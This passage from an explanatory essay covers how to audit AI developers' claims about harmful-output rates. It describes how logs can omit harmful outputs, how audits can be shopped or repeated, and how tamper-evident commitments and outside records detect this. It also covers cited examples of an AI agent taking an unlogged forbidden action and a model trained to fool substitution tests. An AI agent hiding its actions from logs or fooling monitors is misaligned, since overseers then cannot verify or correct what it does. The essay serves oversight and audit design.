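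The case therefore thoroughly tested the inference from the sample to the log, and several experts searched for copies separately. Word-for-word copying is also much easier to label than most harms. The dispute is about the inference from the log to everything ChatGPT wrote, and a larger sample from the same log would not resolve it. The sample also contains no evidence about current models.

### An outside sample of Grok's images

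Outsiders can sample a model's outputs without the developer's logs when they are posted publicly. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked the chatbot Grok to edit photographs of people, and the results were posted publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. In January 2026 it estimated that about 3 million of the images were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children.

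The second estimate implies about 100 such images in the sample. With that count, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, so the sample was large enough to establish the scale of the problem. The labels are less certain, because the group used AI to help classify the images and a picture does not reliably show a person's age. The group also reviewed the images without the users' requests, so it could not tell how many were edits of real photographs or whether the people in them had consented.

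xAI, which makes Grok, could not have removed images from an internal log to improve this result, though posts deleted before the group collected its data could still be missing. The sample also covered only public images, over a short period when this use of Grok was unusually popular. It supports a claim about what Grok posted on X in those 11 days. An estimate for private use of Grok, or for later months, would need other data.

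### Audited figures from social media

Social media companies have published harm rates for longer than AI developers have. Meta has people label samples of content views to estimate prevalence, the share of views that were of material breaking its rules. Its first figure for hate speech on Facebook, for the third quarter of 2020, was 10 to 11 views in every 10,000. Counting views rather than posts gives more weight to posts that more people see. This distinction matters less for chatbots, because a private reply usually has one reader.

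In 2022, Meta published an assessment by the accounting firm EY of its enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021. EY concluded that Meta had fairly stated the figures, in all material respects, according to Meta's own criteria. EY tested whether Meta calculated its figures as it said it did, which no outsider has tested for the AI rates above. An assessment of this kind might have caught the transcription error in OpenAI's registered forecasts. But EY was not asked whether Meta's definition of hate speech was good, and it gave no probability that its conclusion was wrong.

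The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. The auditor examines whether the company complies with the law and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Companies must also report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation, including error rates. The audits cover many duties, such as assessing risks and handling complaints, so a positive opinion does not mean that harmful content is below any particular rate. The law also gives auditors access to a company's data and staff. Without a similar law for AI developers, an auditor of AI logs would have to negotiate that access.

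### Reporting duties for chatbots

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027. They must say how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year and describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts.

The number of referrals is a count without a denominator, not a harm rate. It would rise if the service gained users, if more of them were in distress, or if the operator got better at noticing distress, and an operator could truthfully report zero referrals if its chatbot missed every crisis.

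## What a sample cannot show when the developer keeps the logs

A random sample of a log supports conclusions only about that log, whether records are missing from it by accident or, as the publishers suing OpenAI allege, deliberately.

Suppose a model produces a million outputs, about 1,500 of them harmful, and 1,000 of the harmful ones never reach the log. The log then holds 999,000 outputs, about 500 of them harmful, which gives a rate of about 0.05% when the true rate is about 0.15%. An auditor testing the claim that the rate is below 0.1% would accept it after about 12,000 labels. An auditor who labelled all 999,000 logged outputs would accept the same false claim with complete confidence.

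If m is the share of outputs missing from the log, h is the harm rate among them, and L is the log's own rate, then

true rate = (1 − m)L + mh.

Sampling estimates only the harmful-output rate in the log. An auditor who doesn't know how many of the missing outputs are harmful has to allow for all of them being harmful, which adds almost the full missing share to the overall rate. The auditor can do this by testing the log against a lower threshold. With evidence that at most 0.02% of outputs are missing, the threshold would be 0.08% instead of 0.1%. By direct calculation, accepting a log with a rate of 0.05% would then take about 25,000 labels instead of 12,000. If as much as 0.1% of outputs could be missing, the threshold would fall to zero and no log could pass.

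### Gaps, alterations and repeated attempts

Many gaps in the logs have innocent causes. A developer may delete outputs after a month, exclude users who opted out, or lose records when a server crashes. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) treats such losses separately from tampering, and asks whether the record of an AI agent's actions "remains complete and fast under real load".

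An innocent gap in the log can be large and still have little effect on the harm rate. If a tenth of all outputs are missing and their harm rate is double the log's 0.05%, the true rate is only 0.055%. In the first example, the gap was a hundred times smaller but tripled the rate, because all the missing outputs were harmful. Innocent gaps can also be selective, for instance if users tend to delete conversations that upset them.

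Alteration means removing or changing records to improve the result. In selective reporting, the developer chooses which product, month or audit the public hears about, and can leave every record intact.

A developer can mislead readers by running several audits and reporting only one that passes. If each audit has a 5% chance of passing a false claim, the chance that at least one of 14 independent audits passes it is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. Labeling a sample of 12,000 outputs at 30 seconds each takes about 100 hours, so a large company could easily run 14 audits. Someone who reads only the successful report has no way to know about the other 13.

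The simplest remedy is to register every audit publicly before drawing its sample, and to publish every result, including "not certified". If the number of attempts is known in advance, the auditor can also divide the risk among them. For example, allowing about 0.36% for each of 14 attempts keeps the total risk below 5%. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

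### Answers from elections and accounting

Election auditors have a record that does not depend on the voting machine's software. A faulty scanner can miscount a paper ballot but can't change what is on it. *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) calls a voting system software-independent if an unnoticed change or error in its software cannot undetectably alter the outcome.

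Rivest's 2008 version of *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* treats a voting system as dependent on its software if an adversary who could secretly replace any of that software could then rig the election without fear of detection. An AI developer's log fails this test when the developer's own software writes the only record, because whoever replaced that software could drop outputs and leave no trace for an auditor to find.

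The test does not require perfect detection. Rivest considers a voting system software-independent if enough voters check their printed ballots, even though some never look at them. He sums up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system".

Paper ballots can also go missing. Rivest notes that Bayesian audits check how officials interpreted and counted the ballots, but not whether officials kept them safe. A compliance audit checks that, and includes "ballot accounting", a set of checks that the list of ballots is accurate. In *Evidence-Based Elections*, Stark and Wagner (2012) proposed combining software-independent voting, compliance audits and risk-limiting audits so that an election produces convincing evidence of its outcome. The compliance audit has to come first, because even a full hand count can confirm the wrong winner if some ballots are missing. Appel and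 Stark (2020) argue that a paper trail can check or correct an outcome only if it is trustworthy.

Financial auditors work largely from records that the company itself produced, usually with no equivalent of voter-verified paper. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, requires auditors to test whether such records are accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over them. Asking the staff is not enough by itself. The standard also states that more evidence of the same type "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence", which applies to an auditor who responds to doubts about a log by drawing a larger sample from it.

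A newer rule covers electronic information that a company received from outsiders and then gave to its auditor. According to PCAOB's *Release No. 2025-004* (2025), it applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The auditor has to learn how the company received and processed the information, and test either whether the company modified it or the controls that would prevent modification. For example, an AI developer might hand over traffic figures from its cloud provider. Getting them directly from the provider would be simpler for the auditor, since PCAOB treats evidence from independent sources, and evidence that auditors obtain themselves, as more reliable.

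Auditors check both that recorded events happened (occurrence) and that all events were recorded (completeness). To test occurrence, they pick an entry in the books and look for outside evidence of it. To test completeness, they start from outside evidence, such as a supplier's invoice, and look for the matching entry in the books. A random sample from an AI developer's log contains only recorded outputs, so it cannot test whether the log is complete.

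### Why a log cannot prove its own completeness

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a version of this limit for AI agents, which take actions such as sending emails. Zhao calls a claim auditable if four things are fixed before the verdict: the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the decision rule. The proof compares two cases. In the first, the agent took only permitted actions and logged them all. In the second, it also took a forbidden action and did not log it. The logs are identical, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. The claim that the agent took only permitted actions is true only in the first case, so a rule that is never wrong cannot accept it in either.

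The same argument applies to a harm rate. An honest log of 999,000 outputs looks exactly like a log of the same size that omits 1,000 harmful ones. A Bayesian auditor can assign a probability to each possibility, but the sample doesn't change those probabilities. Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% probability that, whatever the log contains, enough harmful outputs are missing to make the claim false. The probability that the claim is false for the whole service then stays at 10% or more after any number of labels, even though the upset probability for the log can fall to 1% or lower.

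Zhao's result also covers logs with signatures or hash chains, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it. These protect existing entries, but if an action was never logged, the existing entries all remain valid. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log of an agent's own software. A hash chain maintained by the same software detected none, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

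The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that nothing outside its control recorded the omitted ones. An auditor of a harm rate cannot assume that the developer never invents outputs, because invented harmless outputs would lower the rate. But the auditor can arrange for outputs to be recorded outside the developer's control, so that the second assumption no longer holds.

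### Fixing the log before the draw

A commitment prevents the developer from changing the log unnoticed once it knows which outputs the auditor will read. It relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, and nobody should be able to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

1. The developer computes a fingerprint for every output in the log, combines the fingerprints in pairs to make new ones, and repeats this until only one remains.
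2. The developer publishes the final fingerprint and the number of outputs.
3. The auditor generates the random seed in public, and the seed determines which outputs to label.
4. The developer hands over each selected output, together with the fingerprints needed to recompute the published one. For a log of a billion outputs, this takes about 30 fingerprints per selected output.

If the recomputed fingerprint matches, the output was in the log before anyone knew the seed. This assumes only that the hash function is secure and that the developer could not predict or influence the seed.

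The developer may be unable to produce some of the selected outputs, perhaps because a user has asked for deletion. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) says that deletion policies must preserve enough of a hash chain to keep it verifiable. A developer can do this by deleting the text and keeping its fingerprint. The auditor can then count the missing text as harmful. If 0.03% of the outputs in a log are missing and another 0.05% are harmful, the audit works with a rate of 0.08% and needs about 70,000 labels instead of 12,000. Deleting text promptly for privacy could therefore greatly increase the number of labels needed to certify a true claim.

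The more often a developer commits to its logs, the less time it has to tamper with them. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) cites Certificate Transparency, a public system for recording the certificates that identify websites, which uses signed fingerprints and checks that they are consistent with one another. A developer that published a fingerprint of its logs every hour could not wait for a complaint or news story before deciding which outputs to leave out, but it could still leave out anything its own filters flagged within the hour.

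*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which stores fingerprints of agent logs on a blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal. *Mandato* (2026), however, states that an auditor with the log, its checkpoints and some public material can verify both "completeness and integrity" without trusting the operator. That claim is reasonable for records that entered the chain. But the log is a complete record of what the agent did only if no action can bypass the recorder, and fingerprints cannot show that.

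### Comparing the log with outside records

The easiest outside record to obtain is a count. For an AI service, a cloud host or network operator might supply an independent count of replies. Officials at a polling station can do a similar check by comparing the number of ballots with the number of voters who signed in. Rivest warns that an electronic sign-in book with no paper copy defeats this check, because officials then have to trust its software.

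Traffic counts are much better at detecting invented outputs than missing ones. A developer would have to triple the size of its log to bring a rate of 0.15% down to 0.05% by adding harmless outputs, and even a rough count would reveal that. It could achieve the same reduction by leaving out harmful outputs, which would shrink the log by only 0.1%. Retried requests, cancelled replies and different ways of counting could easily cause a larger discrepancy.

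An auditor can also create outside records by sending test requests from ordinary customer accounts and saving the replies, then check whether the committed log contains them. If a log loses 0.1% of its outputs at random, the chance that it contains all 3,000 replies from a test is about 5%. Finding all 3,000 is therefore good evidence that random loss is no more than about 0.1%. The table shows the corresponding limits for other numbers of saved replies.

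| Outside copies, all found in the log | Random loss ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 100 | Above 3% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
| 15,000 | Above 0.02% |

With a threshold of 0.1%, harmful outputs amounting to the entire permitted rate could be missing from the logs even after 3,000 successful tests. An auditor would need about 15,000 successful tests to support the 0.02% allowance in the earlier calculation.

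Targeted loss is much harder to rule out. If only harmful outputs are missing, an auditor's requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas will all appear in the log. Harmful replies are a far better test. In the example, the log omits two thirds of the harmful outputs, so an auditor who had received just three harmful replies would have about a 4% chance of finding all three in the log. An auditor whose requests matched real use perfectly would get three harmful replies from about 2,000 requests on average, but a person in crisis or someone who has talked to a chatbot for months is hard to imitate. Provoking harmful replies may also break the developer's terms of service. Brundage and colleagues want legal safe harbours for audits and safety research done in good faith.

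The developer might also recognise the auditor's accounts. Rivest raised this problem with parallel testing, in which officials cast test votes on a few machines during an election. The tests have to be very thorough to detect an error that could change the outcome, and malicious software may receive a signal that it is being tested. In an AI audit, real customers' accounts would be harder to recognise than the auditor's new ones.

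Third-party capture avoids the need to imitate users. In Zhao's worked example, a firm claims that its AI agent sends external emails with attachments only after a person approves them. The agent's signed log passes every check but lists three such emails, while the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the extra email outside its logged path, but the log may also have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao therefore draws no conclusion about that email until another record shows who sent it.

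A business that uses a model through an API can keep its own copy of each reply. An auditor could draw a random sample of those copies and look for each one in the developer's log. This would test whether the log is complete for those customers, but not for private users of the developer's own app.

Whoever captures the outputs also has to be reliable. Gateways that connect customers to several AI models could do this, but a gateway that switched to cheaper models, cut replies short or misreported usage would not provide a reliable record of what the model produced. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) presents a method for checking gateways for these faults.

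Receipts could let ordinary users check for missing replies. Some cryptographic voting systems give each voter a receipt that, as Rivest explains, lets the voter verify the recorded vote without revealing it to anyone else. A chatbot could similarly attach a signed fingerprint to each reply, and the user's app could later check that the published commitment includes it. If 1,000 replies were missing and each had a 1% chance of being checked, the chance of nobody noticing would be about 0.004%. The app would have to come from someone other than the developer, or users would again rely on the developer's software.

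Without receipts, an auditor can ask users to donate conversations. These can reveal records missing from the log, but they cannot measure the harm rate because donors are not a random sample of users. Moore and colleagues' 19 users, who reported psychological harm, had the kind of conversation that test requests are unlikely to produce. If an auditor found all ten of ten donated harmful replies in the log, that would be strong evidence that the log was not missing two thirds of such replies, provided the donors' replies were no more likely to be logged than other people's. A loss of 20% would still be quite possible. The auditor also has to check that the copies are genuine. An official export from the developer proves little, because it may come from the same database as the log.

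### Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Hardware attestation uses a protected area of a processor to sign a statement about the software it is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes it for a public agency that uses a model to assess grant applications. Without seeing the model, an outsider could verify that the approved model, scoring rules and prompt were loaded, that the model assessed the file the applicant submitted, and that nobody changed the result afterwards.

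A chatbot developer could attest each reply in the same way. The auditor would then know that the stated model produced the logged text, as long as the chip's manufacturer is trustworthy and nobody has broken the chip's protections. Attestation alone would not reveal replies generated on other computers. Leaving replies out of the log would be much harder if users' apps refused any reply without a valid attestation and the protected software logged each reply before releasing it. A missing record would attract more attention in the grant system, because applicants know what they submitted and expect a result.

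A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving a statement about hidden data without revealing anything else about the data. A developer could use one to show that a particular classifier, applied to every output in a committed log, flagged no more than 0.05% of the outputs. The auditor would not see any conversations, so this could protect privacy better than any audit in which people read the outputs. However, the proof would not show that the classifier's labels were correct or that the log was complete. Producing such proofs for a large model also takes far more computation than running the model.

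### Tests of AI providers from outside

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested for several kinds of dishonesty by AI providers without using the providers' logs. One kind concerns billing, because customers usually pay per token, which is a word or part of a word, and the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. A provider could divide "Morocco" into three tokens instead of one and charge more for the same answer.

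*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a test for detecting providers that overreport token counts. For each reply, the auditor uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would normally use for that text, and subtracts the estimate from the number reported. The auditor tracks these differences with an e-process, which rises when the provider reports too many tokens, and flags the provider when it exceeds 20. In experiments with several open models, the test detected misreporting after fewer than about 70 replies and kept false alarms below 5%. The test requires the model's next-token probabilities, so auditing a proprietary model would require the provider's cooperation or a law mandating access.

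A provider might also count tokens correctly but make the model give longer answers than necessary. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested for this by sending each question twice, once with an added instruction encouraging a longer answer. The instruction makes much less difference if the provider has already lengthened the answers. On four open models, the method detected 85.1% of cases on average, with false alarms below 2%. It also flagged 7 of 15 commercial services. The flags are consistent with deliberate lengthening but do not prove it, because the researchers could not see how the services produced their answers.

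Other tests check whether a cheaper model is being served in place of the one advertised. In *SLICE*, Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron (2026) mixed real replies from two versions of the Qwen3 model in known proportions and estimated the share from the smaller one. When the auditor checked after every reply, their method's error rate stayed below the intended 10%, but the error rate of an interval designed for a fixed sample size exceeded it. An auditor must be able to run both models to use the method. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* also cites work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one and fool such tests.

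These tests avoid the missing-log problem because the auditor receives every reply directly. They need few replies because the dishonesty affects a large share of them. If a provider substituted a cheaper model for only one request in 1,000, a test of 70 requests would include a substituted reply just 7% of the time. Outside tests of harmful outputs have the same problem, and the auditor also has to guess what real users ask. Outside tests could still support a log audit by confirming that the audited model is the one customers get.

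### Assurance levels and the cost of access

Many of the stronger checks need the developer's cooperation. Brundage, who works at the auditing institute AVERI, and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much an audit depends on the developer's honesty.

| Level | Typical length | Access includes | What the audit can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The model through an API, some internal documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
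| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of training and testing logs, staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud, problems outside the samples | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Detailed logs with cryptographic records of their origin | Compromised monitoring, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the infrastructure, attested hardware, surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

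Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

A Bayesian audit of developer-supplied logs would probably provide at most AAL-2 assurance, however low its upset probability. At that level, auditors assume that the developer is not actively deceiving them. They can catch sloppy practices and cherry-picked results, both of which matter for a published harm rate. But a reader who suspects deliberate omission would need the kind of evidence Brundage and colleagues reserve for higher levels.

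Internal auditors could do some of the work sooner by checking whether logging systems capture the relevant interactions. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe auditors who work for the company but report to its board. They expect checks of logging systems to stay valid longer than tests of the model, because logging systems change more slowly. Conventional IT auditors already have many of the skills needed. Keeping the work inside the company also limits the exposure of sensitive data, but makes the audit somewhat less independent.

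According to Zhao, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The requirement applies from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It does not specify which records would be enough to settle a given claim, or require anyone other than the developer to write them. Many chatbots may not count as high-risk.

Privacy is the strongest objection to an independent record, because a second copy of people's conversations could also be stolen. Zhao suggests that the outside record should contain only the fields needed for the verdict, with limits on access and retention. A gateway could store a fingerprint of each reply instead of its text, which would let the auditor confirm that the developer's log includes every reply, though someone would still have to read the sampled outputs.

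Developers also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Traffic counts reveal how well a product is doing, and giving auditors technical access creates another way for information to leak. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors examine sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements, and using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share. Summaries seem poorly suited to checking whether records are complete, since the AI could leave out the ones the auditor is looking for.

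The basic checks cost much less than independent capture and attested hardware, so cost is a weaker objection to them. The fingerprints take little compute, registering an audit costs almost nothing, and a program can send several thousand test requests. Together, these checks protect against changes after the draw, hidden repetitions and random losses above about 0.1%. Independent capture and attested hardware are worth paying for mainly when the developer has a strong reason to omit harmful outputs, for example because a regulator will withdraw the model if the claim fails.
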